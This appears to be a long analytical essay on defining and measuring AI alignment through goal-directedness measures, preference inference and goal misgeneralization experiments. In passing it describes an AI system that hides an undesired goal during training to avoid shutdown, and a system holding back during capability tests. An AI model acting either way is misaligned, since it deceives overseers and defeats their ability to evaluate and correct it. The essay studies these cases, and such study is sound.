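Two of Kenton's co-authors later helped to develop maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures goal-directedness by degree instead of giving a yes or no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) present it in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. One of their several complaints about the earlier procedure was that it requires the modeller to label some variables, such as how slippery the ice is, as "mechanisms". Whether she does so can change whether the procedure finds an agent in the same situation.

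MEG applies to any variable in a causal model that we might regard as a decision. Such a variable is goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming it optimizes that function. In the simplest example, a mouse smells whether the cheese is on its left or its right, which are equally likely, and then moves towards or away from it.

Before testing the supposition, one has to know what it predicts. A perfectly competent mouse would always reach the cheese, but a clumsy one might have the same goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use a whole set of predictions, one for each level of success. For every expected utility *u* that some policy could achieve, they take the policy that achieves exactly *u* and is otherwise as random as possible. The measure of randomness is entropy, *H*, which is highest when every option is equally likely.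 Taking the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond how well it does. The policy set for a utility function *U* is

$$\Pi_U = \bigcup_{u}\; \underset{\pi \,:\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] = u}{\operatorname{arg\,max}}\; H(\pi)$$

where *π* is a policy and 𝔼<sub>π</sub>[*U*] is the expected utility of following it. For the mouse, these are the policies of going towards the cheese with some fixed probability *q*, whichever side it is on, for every *q* from 0 to 1.

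The score of an actual policy *π* is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

The sum covers each decision *D* the system makes. Pa<sub>D</sub> is the information available for that decision, and |*D*| is the number of options. The first logarithm measures how well a policy *π′* from the set predicts what the system does. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The second logarithm measures the same thing for a prediction that treats all the options as equally likely. The score is the difference between the two, averaged over what the system actually does, using the *π′* that predicts best.

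Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and that *U* is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The best prediction from the set is *q* = 0.8, and with natural logarithms the average of the first term is

$$0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 \approx -0.50$$

A guess that gives each direction probability ½ scores log ½ ≈ −0.69. The mouse's MEG is therefore −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. Predicting with *q* = 0.6 would have given only 0.10, and *q* = 0.9 only 0.15. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, *q* = 1 predicts every move, so its MEG is 0 + 0.69 = 0.69.

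MacDermott and colleagues interpret these numbers as how much evidence there is that the policy is goal-directed and not random. If eight of the first mouse's ten moves are towards the cheese, that sequence is about seven times as probable for a mouse with *q* = 0.8 as for one that moves at random.

They prove three propositions about the measure.

1. *Rescaling the utility function makes no difference.* Multiplying every utility by the same number (other than zero) or adding the same number to each leaves MEG unchanged. Policies that had equal expected utility before the change still do afterwards, so the policy set is the same. If cheese is worth 10 and no cheese is worth 4, the first mouse still scores 0.19. A more obvious method, which puts the utilities straight into a standard formula for noisy choice, lacks this property. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, doubling the utilities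 would improve the prediction from −0.13 to −0.018, as if the mouse had become keener.

2. *MEG lies between zero and a maximum.* It can't be negative, because the completely random policy always belongs to the set and does exactly as well as chance. It can't exceed the sum of log |*D*| over all the decisions, because no prediction is better than perfect. A random policy scores zero. A policy reaches the maximum if it is the only optimal policy, or the only worst one. The maximum is 0.69 for one choice between two directions and 6.9 for ten of them, so scores from tasks of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

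3. *A system isn't goal-directed towards anything it can't affect.* If nothing that *U* depends on is downstream of the system's decisions, all policies have the same expected utility. The most random of them is the completely random one, so it is the only member of the set and the score is zero.

If nobody knows what the system might be optimizing, one can calculate MEG for every utility function in some class and take the highest score.

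### Experiments on a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The player starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. Wind sometimes blows the player one square further up than its move would take it. The player loses 1 point for each step, or 10 for each step on the cliff, and gains 10 for reaching the goal.

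The first experiment made the best policy act at random some of the time. With respect to the points in the game, the policy scored 2.4 when it acted at random 10% of the time and 0.20 at 50%. At 80% and 90%, the scores were close to zero (0.001 and 0.008). The experiment also used a small neural network to search for the utility function that best fitted each policy, and those scores fell from 26.1 to 0.09. As the player's behaviour became more random, it stopped looking directed towards any goal.

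In the second experiment, the player always followed the best policy, but the goal grew from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the actual goal | MEG for the best-fitting goal found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual goal mostly falls as the goal gets easier, though it rises a little at the end. More policies do well on an easy goal, so doing well on it is weaker evidence of pursuing it. The scores in the last column stay high because the player always went to the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal that contained only those squares predicted its route better. In the first row, the search found a worse fit than the actual goal. The search can miss the best function, so MacDermott and colleagues treat its result as a lower bound.

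These experiments are very small. MacDermott and colleagues say the calculation may be intractable for larger problems and requires being able to run different policies in the system's environment.

### From goal-directedness to alignment

MacDermott and colleagues offer MEG as a measure of goal-directedness, not alignment. Two changes can make it a measure of alignment.

The first is to use the external target as the utility function instead of searching for the best-fitting one. Such a search would give any system with a deterministic policy the maximum score with respect to its own actions, if the class of utility functions is broad enough.

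The second change concerns direction. A mouse that *avoids* the cheese with probability 0.8 also scores 0.19, because *q* = 0.2 is in the policy set and predicts its moves just as well. This follows from the first proposition, since multiplying the utilities by −1 turns one mouse's goal into the other's. MacDermott and colleagues notice this and suggest an optional correction in a footnote, which makes the score negative if the system does worse than random behaviour would. With both changes, the alignment of a policy *π* with a target *U* is

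$$A_U(\pi) = \operatorname{sign}\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}[U]\big) \times \mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)$$

| Chance of moving towards the cheese | MEG | Alignment with getting the cheese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

The target can include an instruction. Suppose a robot always fetches whichever fruit its owner asks for, and she asks for apples and oranges equally often. If the target is "fetch oranges", the robot scores zero, since it fetches them only half the time. If the target is "fetch what she asks for", it scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues similarly point out that one can't fully see the goal-directedness of a system that follows instructions unless the utility function depends on the instruction.

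The measure handles the stopped clock well if the test covers the whole day. A clock face can show 720 different times to the minute. Over a day, the stopped clock is right as often as a random display would be, so it scores zero. If an inspector looked only at ten past four, the clock would get the perfect score of log 720, about 6.6. MacDermott and colleagues recognise that MEG reflects only the situations a system actually encounters, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move leads them into different situations. They suggest that deliberately changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might help.

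The faulty thermostats are harder. Suppose a room is equally likely to be cold or warm each evening, and the target is for it to end up comfortable. With a working heater, a normal thermostat scores 0.69 and one with reversed wiring scores −0.69. With a dead heater, even the normal thermostat scores zero, because its switching can't affect the room. To give it credit, an engineer has to score the same switching in a model of a house where the heater works. (Everitt and colleagues proposed a different measure in 2025 that estimates what a system is capable of before judging what it does.)

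If we treat the direction in which a ball rolls in a bowl as a decision, the goal of reaching the bottom predicts it every time, so the ball gets the maximum score of 0.69, like the perfect mouse. MEG compares the goal's predictions only with chance. Dennett would also compare them with the predictions of physics, as Orseau and colleagues do with their devices, and physics predicts the ball's motion well. MEG is therefore too permissive as a measure of whether the ball has a goal, but this isn't a problem for someone willing to call the ball a simple case of alignment.

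Another limitation is that a low positive score may mean only that the target was easy. In the cliff experiments, a player that served a three-square goal perfectly scored less than half as much as one that served a one-square goal perfectly. A high positive score is still good evidence that a system works for the target.

### Absent cheese and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard think that behavioural measures confuse pursuing a goal with being able to reach it. They imagine a grid with no cheese. Every strategy is equally good at obtaining cheese there, so a mouse that wanders at random looks the same as one searching for cheese. They conclude that, without some qualification, the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. They make a similar point about a stone in place of the mouse, since a stone can't move towards the cheese or away from it.

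The third proposition answers this for the score, since the mouse can't affect whether it gets cheese and its MEG is therefore zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in this grid, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. That is true, but it is a problem only if we compare a score with the best possible one. If the score measures evidence, zero means that the grid provides no evidence of goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues warn that this doesn't imply a lack of goal-directedness. A mouse that is really searching for cheese would still score zero, as would Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole if the target is catching a mouse.

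Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the cheese with a black hole. Whichever way the mouse moves, it ends up inside, so random behaviour is again as good as any other. They think whether the third proposition helps here depends on how one models the mouse's influence. For example, its moves might lead to different states that have the same utility. But the proof requires only that every policy has the same expected utility. That holds if the mouse always falls in, so the score is zero whichever model one uses. The score would not be zero if the utility function also counted something the mouse can change, such as how long it takes to fall in.

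Their objection about several agents is more serious. They put two mice in the grid, each of which can smell the cheese and see what the other does. If one mouse sees the other move away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best policy then depends on the other's, which creates a loop in the causal model, and MEG requires a model without loops. Game-theoretic methods can handle such loops, but Rajcic and Søgaard say that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An assistant and its principal are in a similar position if each adjusts to what the other does, so the problem affects the cases where people most want to measure alignment.

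Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measures show how well a formal model fits a system, and that we can't claim they reveal an objective property of the system. This is less of a problem for a measure of alignment than for a measure of goal-directedness, because a claim about alignment is already about how a system relates to a target someone has specified.

### Whether the intentions have moved to the observer

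Dennett's definition treats a goal as a way of predicting a system, which seems to require an observer who adopts a stance, expects certain things to happen and finds some methods more convenient than others. Those are mental states, so the definition may only move intentions from the system to the observer.

This is a problem for some versions of the view. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote Dennett's 1987 sketch of what he saw as an emerging consensus among philosophers that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, although people can hardly do without talking about them. If that is true of everyone, it is true of the observer too. Her beliefs about the system would then depend on how someone else interprets her, and so on without end.

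Dennett can answer that observers discover the patterns they use. Another course page, Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, quotes his example of a Martian who traces physical events in every detail and an Earthling who predicts the outcome from what people believe and want. The Earthling's correct prediction looks like a miracle to anyone who doesn't know about beliefs and desires. Dennett says that these patterns hold despite physical variations that might as well be random. A Martian who missed them would be missing something about the people it was watching. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett describes his position as a mild realism about beliefs.

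The formal measures offer another answer by replacing the observer with a calculation. Orseau and colleagues describe theirs as the reasoning of a mechanical observer. Once someone has specified a policy, a utility function and a causal model, MEG is a fixed number that doesn't depend on what anyone believes or wants. People still have to choose the variables, and different choices can give different results. Kenton and colleagues say that if a model leaves out a system's real objective, their procedure may instead label something that leads to it as the objective. For example, if a model of the mouse left out the cheese, the procedure might label being in the right-hand square as the mouse's goal.

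So the predictive definition doesn't require an interpreter's intentions, though somebody still has to make choices to set it up. It may attribute intentions to the system, depending on whether one accepts Dennett's claim that any system whose behaviour one can reliably and extensively predict in this way is a believer in the fullest sense. If he is right, a system that passes the test has beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them than being predictable in this way. Otherwise, it may have none. The scores are the same in either case, so one can use them to define alignment without deciding whether he is right.

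MEG also leaves out beliefs, which Dennett's own method includes. It compares what a system does with what would serve the target in the observer's model of the world, even if the system has no access to some of the facts in that model. Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo addressed beliefs in a 2022 proposal. According to MacDermott and colleagues, they consider simple machines whose output depends on their internal state, and ask whether an observer can interpret that state as beliefs about features of the world that the machine can't observe. Suppose a mechanical mouse detects cheese on its left, loses the scent and keeps going left. An observer might interpret its internal state as a belief that the cheese is on the left. This is still an interpretation, but it has to fit the machine's internal states as well as its movements.

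## Whether behaviour can show which goal a system serves

More than one goal can predict a system's behaviour perfectly. Scheffler, who raised the problem of the cat at the empty mousehole, also objected that feedback behaviour can fit several goals at once. Suppose a cat follows a fishmonger down the street, turning whenever he turns. It ends up next to the fishmonger, his basket and the fish inside, so on the cybernetic definition it could be pursuing any of them. Most people would say it wants the fish. Wimsatt writes in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’* that critics such as Scheffler and Taylor mainly attacked the definition for treating a system as a "black box".

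Philosophers of mind discuss a similar problem about frogs. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which are mostly flies in its pond. It may also snap at a lead pellet rolled past it. The frog could be trying to catch food and making a mistake, or it could be successfully catching what it was after, a small, dark, moving thing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two answers based on evolution. They concern what a state of the frog's brain represents, but one can ask the same about the goal of the snap. On benefit-based theories, the state represents whatever made snapping useful to the frog's ancestors, which was food. Neander answers that the frog's visual system has never been sensitive to nutrition, so evolution can't have selected it for that sensitivity. In her view, the state represents something small, dark and moving. The frog can still make mistakes on this view,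 since one with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs. But Neander doesn't count snapping at the pellet as a mistake, as her opponents do. Both sides agree about what the frog does, so watching it snap at more pellets won't settle the argument.

Goals can also differ in how specific they are. Rajcic and Søgaard treat a goal as a list of conditions, $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, and a more specific goal as the same list with one more condition, $p_{n+1}$. A tennis player who wins easily in an hour may have wanted to win, to win by a certain margin or to win in less than a certain time. A mouse that eats a piece of mozzarella may want cheese, mozzarella or only that brand. Offering it another brand would test the last possibility but would leave open whether it wants cheese in general or only here and now. Each experiment can rule out some extra conditions,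 but someone can always propose another.

### Splitting a policy into a goal and a way of planning

These examples mostly assume that the system is good at getting what it wants. If it may also be bad at it, its behaviour is compatible with any goal at all, as Armstrong and Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function fit her policy *π* if

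$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only the policy *π* and has to infer both the planner *p* and the reward function *R*. In their first theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof is very short, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and produces *π*.

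Consider again the mouse that moves towards cheese 80% of the time. At least three descriptions fit it.

| What the mouse wants | How it plans | Chance of moving towards cheese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese (+1 with cheese, −1 without) | Takes the better option 80% of the time | 80% |
| To avoid cheese (−1 with cheese, +1 without) | Takes the worse option 80% of the time | 80% |
| Nothing (0 either way) | Has a fixed habit of moving towards the smell 80% of the time | 80% |

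An observer who starts by giving each of the three descriptions a probability of one third will still do so after watching a hundred moves, because any given sequence of moves is equally likely under all three. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the complete policy, so further observation can't help her.

A mouse that hates cheese and keeps choosing it by mistake sounds far-fetched, and it is tempting to reject it as too complicated. To test this idea, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the cheese-hating mouse is hardly more complicated than the cheese-loving one. Let −*p* be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

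$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

The reversed pair therefore always fits the policy too, and describing it takes only two extra minus signs.

Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't rule out the mouse with no goal. Any program that describes a planner and a reward function can produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, so the policy can't be much more complicated than the simplest pair that fits it. A description of a system without a goal needs only the policy and a short instruction to ignore rewards, so it can't be much more complicated either. Such a system can even perform the same calculation as one that wants cheese, provided no part of the calculation is labelled a reward.

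Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the split people would consider reasonable is more complicated than these. For a human, it would have to include the exact strength of every bias. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about rationality also vary between cultures, and people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

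The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the intended split can be written as a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, which nobody has defined satisfactorily. This is a gap in the argument, but it doesn't help the observer much, because she would already need to know the intended split to invent a language that favours it.

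The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to help the mouse. Suppose a robot has to decide whether to give it cheese. If the robot guesses wrongly, the mouse gets −1 when it could have had +1, a loss of 2. If the robot tosses a coin, the mouse gets 0 on average, a loss of 1 whatever it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that no policy can guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible loss, so the robot can't guarantee a smaller average loss than the coin toss gives.

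"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) concludes that to infer a system's goal from its behaviour, an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The observer can't derive these assumptions from the behaviour itself. People must share many of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. Dennett's intentional stance includes one, because anyone who adopts it predicts that a system will do what serves its desires.

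### Judging a system by a target someone supplies

Defining alignment with an external target avoids much of this difficulty. A householder who wants fewer mice near her cheese doesn't need to know what the mouse wants. The mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time under all three descriptions, so any measure that depends only on its policy gives the same result for each. The signed version of MEG, for example, scores the mouse 0.19 for getting cheese and −0.19 for staying away.

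The principal also has to specify the goal in enough detail. If she wants a system to fetch cheese, she has to say whether mozzarella will do. Likewise, a pond owner who wants fewer flies can count them without knowing whether the frog represents them as food.

The robot's case was different because it was trying to serve the mouse, so its target was what the mouse wanted. An external target helps only if somebody knows what it is. If nobody states it and an AI system has to infer it from the principal's behaviour, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to the principal.

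A second difficulty is that two targets can coincide in every case anyone has observed. Suppose all the cheese the mouse has met was yellow. It gets the same score for the target "get cheese" as for "get something yellow". Then someone puts a yellow sponge on its left and a piece of white cheese on its right, and it goes left. Its past score for getting cheese was accurate, but no one could have predicted this choice from it.

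A system's observed behaviour can fit many policies. Suppose a system can face 20 situations, each with two possible moves, of which the target permits one. An observer sees it make the permitted move in 15 of them. Its policy could still be any of 2⁵ = 32, only one of which gives the permitted move in all 20 situations. In the sixteenth situation, 16 of the 32 policies give the permitted move and 16 give the other. If the observer considers all 32 equally likely, the first 15 successes don't help her predict the next move.

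In practice, she wouldn't consider them equally likely. A mouse that has found cheese by its smell 15 times will probably do so again if the smell is still there. But this prediction relies on an idea about how the mouse finds cheese. She can judge its record without considering its own goal, but a good hypothesis about that goal may be her best way to predict what it will do in new situations.

### Powers's test for the controlled variable

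An observer can also create the situations in which her hypotheses disagree. Suppose a rat gets one food pellet for every *n* presses of a lever. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, predicts what happens if the rat is controlling its rate of food and an experimenter adds free pellets to its dish. If it keeps its food at *q* pellets an hour and *d* of them are free, its presses per hour will be

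$$n(q - d)$$

If a rat presses a lever to get 10 pellets an hour, and each pellet takes 5 presses, it would press 50 times an hour. If 4 of the pellets were free, it would press 30 times, and if all 10 were free, it would stop. A rat whose goal was to press the lever would keep pressing. Powers says the predicted decrease in pressing agrees with what experimenters have observed.

A more general version of this method is known as the test for the controlled variable. Powers holds that a control system acts to keep some quantity that it senses at a particular level, and the test identifies the quantity. A simple set-up comes from Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, written for home-computer owners. A person watches three cursors that drift from side to side and moves a handle that affects them all. She chooses one cursor and tries to hold it still. If *H* is the position of the handle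 and the *D*s are slow disturbances that she can't see, the positions of the cursors are

$$C_1 = D_1 + H, \qquad C_2 = D_2 - H, \qquad C_3 = D_3 + H$$

To find out which cursor she chose, an observer can proceed as follows.

1. Pick a variable that she might be controlling, such as *C*₃.
2. Disturb it gently enough for her to be able to correct it.
3. Calculate how much it would vary if her movements had nothing to do with the disturbance. If *D*₃ and *H* each have a variance of 100, *C*₃ should have a variance of 200.
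4. Measure how much it actually varies. If she is holding *C*₃ at zero, then *H* = −*D*₃ and its variance is close to 0. The other cursors follow *D*₁ − *D*₃ and *D*₂ + *D*₃. If all the disturbances have a variance of 100, each of these cursors has a variance of 200, as it would if she weren't controlling it.
5. Check that she has to sense the variable to control it. In an experiment with four cursors, Powers covered the controlled one with a strip of cardboard, and the person lost control of it. Covering the others made no difference.
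6. Repeat the test with other variables she might be controlling.

A variable that varies much less than expected is probably under control. If it varies more than expected, the system is making the disturbances worse, as a thermostat with reversed wiring does.

Someone who looked only at correlations could easily conclude, wrongly, that the person is responding to the disturbance, which she cannot see, and ignoring the cursor she is watching. Powers reports a typical correlation of about 0.995 between the handle and the disturbance (ignoring its sign), but only about 0.1 between the handle and the cursor. The correlation with the cursor is low because she keeps it so still that there is very little movement for the handle to correlate with.

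In another experiment, Powers asked people to move a cursor in a slow rhythm. Without disturbances, the handle and the cursor moved in the same rhythm, so an observer couldn't tell which movement the person was trying to produce. When Powers added disturbances, the cursor kept roughly to the rhythm while the handle moved irregularly, which showed that the person was controlling the cursor.

The test can only confirm a variable that somebody thinks of testing. With four cursors, people can choose to keep two of them level, or three of them in a straight line, and Powers counts 16 such possibilities for a single handle. Suppose someone keeps cursors 1 and 4 level using a handle that moves them in opposite directions. If each disturbance has a variance of 100, each cursor has a variance of 50, compared with the 150 expected if the handle's movements were unrelated to the disturbances. An observer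 who tests the cursors separately might conclude that the person is controlling each one badly, even though she is keeping them perfectly level.

The last part of the test, blocking what the system senses, matters most for alignment. Powers argues that control systems control their inputs, not their effects on the world. On this view, a thermostat controls the temperature of its sensor, which is why a lamp beside the sensor can leave the room cold. Powers says that designers make such a device useful by ensuring that its input depends strictly on what the user wants controlled and by shielding it from other influences. So a thermostat's alignment with the householder's target depends partly on whether other heat sources affect its sensor.

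### What varied environments add

Machine-learning researchers also estimate reward functions from behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a 2016 paper by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that divides the ambiguity about which reward function fits the behaviour into two kinds. One is harmless, since adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best. An observer can remove the other kind by watching the system in enough environments to cover all the ways its actions could lead to outcomes, but only if the system behaves optimally in each one.

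For example, suppose a mouse prefers cheese to nuts and nuts to raisins. Because the scale is arbitrary, let cheese be worth 1 and raisins 0. Its preferences show only that a nut is worth something in between. An experimenter can learn more by offering it a choice between a nut and a gamble that gives cheese with probability *q* and a raisin otherwise. The gamble is worth

$$q \times 1 + (1 - q) \times 0 = q$$

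If the mouse takes the nut when *q* is below 0.7 and the gamble when *q* is above 0.7, a nut is worth 0.7 to the mouse. Each new value of *q* is a new environment, and the mouse's choices across these environments show how much it likes nuts as well as the order of its preferences.

The result is no longer reliable if the mouse makes systematic mistakes. If it treats a probability of 0.7 as 0.6, for example, it switches at the same point although a nut is worth only 0.6 to it. The cheese-hating mouse that always takes the worse option is also still possible. If cheese is worth −1 to it, a nut −0.7 and a raisin 0, it makes exactly the same choices as the first mouse. Armstrong and Mindermann count this as a third kind of ambiguity, which adding more environments doesn't necessarily remove.

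Researchers often assume that people make mistakes at random and choose worse options less often. This can mislead them because many mistakes are systematic. Under this assumption, someone who repeatedly gives in to the same temptation looks like someone who wants to give in. Other researchers have modelled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and estimated them together with the person's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann think that even modest assumptions of this kind may allow an observer to infer the rest from enough data.

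Another option is to measure ability separately. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Everitt and colleagues' 2025 measure compares what a system does on a task with the best it could do using the capabilities it showed in controlled environments. If the system does much worse, it may be unwilling to use them. For the mouse, an experimenter might first test how well it can tell probabilities apart, and then reconsider what its choice between the nut and the gamble shows. This replaces a guess about the planner with a measurement, but it assumes that the system does its best during the measurement. A system that held back would look less capable than it was, and its later failures would look like a lack of ability.

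Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to put systems in realistic simulations and watch how their behaviour changes as the constraints change. They argue that this can reveal features such as persistence without anyone having to define the system's goal. This method would suit a definition of alignment that already has a target. However, they acknowledge that simulations may become less relevant as people find new uses for AI systems.

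### What would settle a case

Behaviour can settle a dispute over which of two goals a system serves if the goals require different actions in some situation that an experimenter can create, and if both sides agree on how competently the system pursues its goals. The yellow sponge and the white cheese are enough to test whether the mouse follows colour. For a thermostat, the lamp makes the sensor's temperature differ from the room's. The experimenter also has to check that the system could sense the difference, since a mouse with a blocked nose might go to the sponge only because it can't smell the cheese.

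When such a situation is too dangerous or expensive to create, looking inside the system may help. Tracing the thermostat's wires shows that it responds to the sensor. Trained networks are harder to read. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, then trained another program to identify the task from a network's weights. The program did no better than chance, and they conclude that many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. But this is weak evidence that a network's goal can't be found inside it, because they examined only the raw weights and not what the network does with them. Testing each network on a few examples from both tasks would probably have shown which one it had learned.

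No behaviour can show whether a frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet. An experimenter can put a motionless fly beside a moving pellet and find that only movement triggers the snap, but those who think the frog is after food will say that this is its crude way of finding food. Behaviour also can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that hates cheese but always chooses the action it expects to satisfy its desires least, because the two would act alike in every possible experiment. For simple systems, there is probably no difference in goals to find. One program might store cheese as +1 and choose the option with the highest number, while another stores it as −1 and chooses the lowest. An engineer could tell them apart by reading the code, but she would have little reason to conclude that the second one dislikes cheese.

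## Whether a failed attempt can be told from a different goal

Someone who wanted oranges and finds apples on the kitchen table can't tell from the fruit whether her assistant made a mistake or wanted to annoy her. He can be aligned with her or not, and in either case he can succeed or fail, so there are four combinations.

| | She gets oranges | She gets apples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned | He wants to please her and knows that she likes oranges | He wants to please her and thinks that she likes apples |
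| Not aligned | He wants to annoy her and thinks that she hates oranges | He wants to annoy her and knows that she likes oranges |

In each column, two assistants with opposite aims bring home the same fruit. Carlsmith gives an extreme example of an aligned failure. Bob wants as many paperclips as possible, and he builds Fred, who also tries to make as many as possible. Fred is fully aligned with Bob even when his efforts reduce the number of paperclips or kill Bob. Shah and colleagues imagine a case of success without alignment, in which an AI system has an undesired goal but knows that its designers may shut it down if it behaves badly, so during training it behaves exactly like a system that does the task as intended.

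Defenders of intent alignment think only "trying" separates an incompetent helper from a competent system with another goal. Their best reason is that more knowledge has opposite effects on the two. Suppose a woman likes oranges. An assistant who wants to please her will start giving her oranges after learning this, while one who wants to annoy her will stop.

The difference also affects how much damage a failure can do. Shah and colleagues describe a program that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had trained alongside a partner that knew the order. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully and lost far more points than it would have by moving at random.

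### What the system would do if it knew more

One substitute for "trying" is a counterfactual: a system is aligned if it would serve the target given more information or ability. To test this without making any claim about the assistant's motives, someone can tell him that his employer prefers oranges and watch what he buys next.

But the answer depends on what the assistant learns. Suppose he would happily cheat his employer but hasn't noticed that she never checks the receipts. If he learns only about the oranges, she gets them at the right price, but if he also learns that she doesn't check the receipts, she pays too much. Whoever evaluates him therefore has to choose which facts to assume he knows.

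Carlsmith prefers to judge a system after a particular process of improvement, but warns that designers may change the system's objectives as they improve it. Suppose a company retrains a shopping robot by rewarding it a thousand times for buying oranges. The robot will probably buy oranges afterwards, whether the retraining corrected a mistake or replaced a goal.

One could allow only improvements that arrive as ordinary inputs, such as a message about the oranges. The system's policy then stays the same, so the message can't have given it a new goal. This works if the system can use the message. The program that followed its partner received its own score as an input, so it had evidence all along that it was going the wrong way. Its goal may have been to follow, or it may never have learned how to respond to a falling score because its partner in training had always been right.

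It makes sense for whoever plans to improve the system to choose which improvement the counterfactual considers. A company about to give a model internet access needs to know what the model would do with that access, and can ignore what it would do if it were omniscient. The counterfactual question then has a definite answer for each plan.

### Programs that fail competently

The best-known experiments on this question used CoinRun, the video game in which a program ran past a coin to reach the end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained programs on levels that varied in layout but always had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The programs earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. When the coin was then put in random places, the programs generally ignored it but still dodged enemies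 and obstacles. They ignored it much less if the coin had been in a random place in 2% of the training levels.

A program that wanted the coin but wrongly believed it was beside the end wall should stop there, even if it could pass through the wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable in a test designed to answer a different question, and the program went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. This makes "move right" a better description of its goal than "get to the wall". The program might still have believed that the coin was always further to the right, but there is little reason to attribute such an elaborate belief to it.

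Success rates can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study, found that after the coin had moved, a program trained in the standard way got it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a comparison program. The small difference may only mean that the first program was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In most of the levels where it succeeded, the coin was probably just on its path. Another program, which kept learning in the new levels without any reward information, turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard program stayed stuck.

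Langosco and colleagues used a calculation from Orseau and colleagues to distinguish a wrong goal from lost ability. The calculation compares descriptions of a system as an agent with descriptions of it as a device. Langosco and colleagues applied it to four kinds of path through a small maze.

| Path through the maze | Probability of being an agent |
| --- | --- |
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 99.99% |
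| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 99.99% |
| Gets stuck after the starting point has moved | 6.7% |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 99.99% |

If a system scores badly but still looks like an agent, the method classifies the failure as goal misgeneralization. If the system no longer looks like an agent, the method classifies the failure as a loss of ability. This is correct for a program that blunders about. But a mouse that wanted cheese and wrongly believed the cheese was still in its usual place would go there and still look like an agent. The method would misclassify this as goal misgeneralization, because it distinguishes coherent failures from incoherent ones and a mistaken belief can produce a coherent failure.

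Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization has the same difficulty. They call a system capable of a task if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well, for example by changing its instructions or training it on a little more data. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as achieving that goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system is capable of achieving the intended goal but behaves consistently with a different one. The definition explicitly doesn't require the system to have a "desire" or any internal representation of a goal.

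Under this definition, the honest assistant counts as pursuing a different goal. He could easily buy oranges, since one sentence from his employer would be enough to "tune" him, and his behaviour is consistent with the goal of buying apples. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional, and one could amend it to count missing information as missing ability. But then someone would have to find out what the assistant knew.

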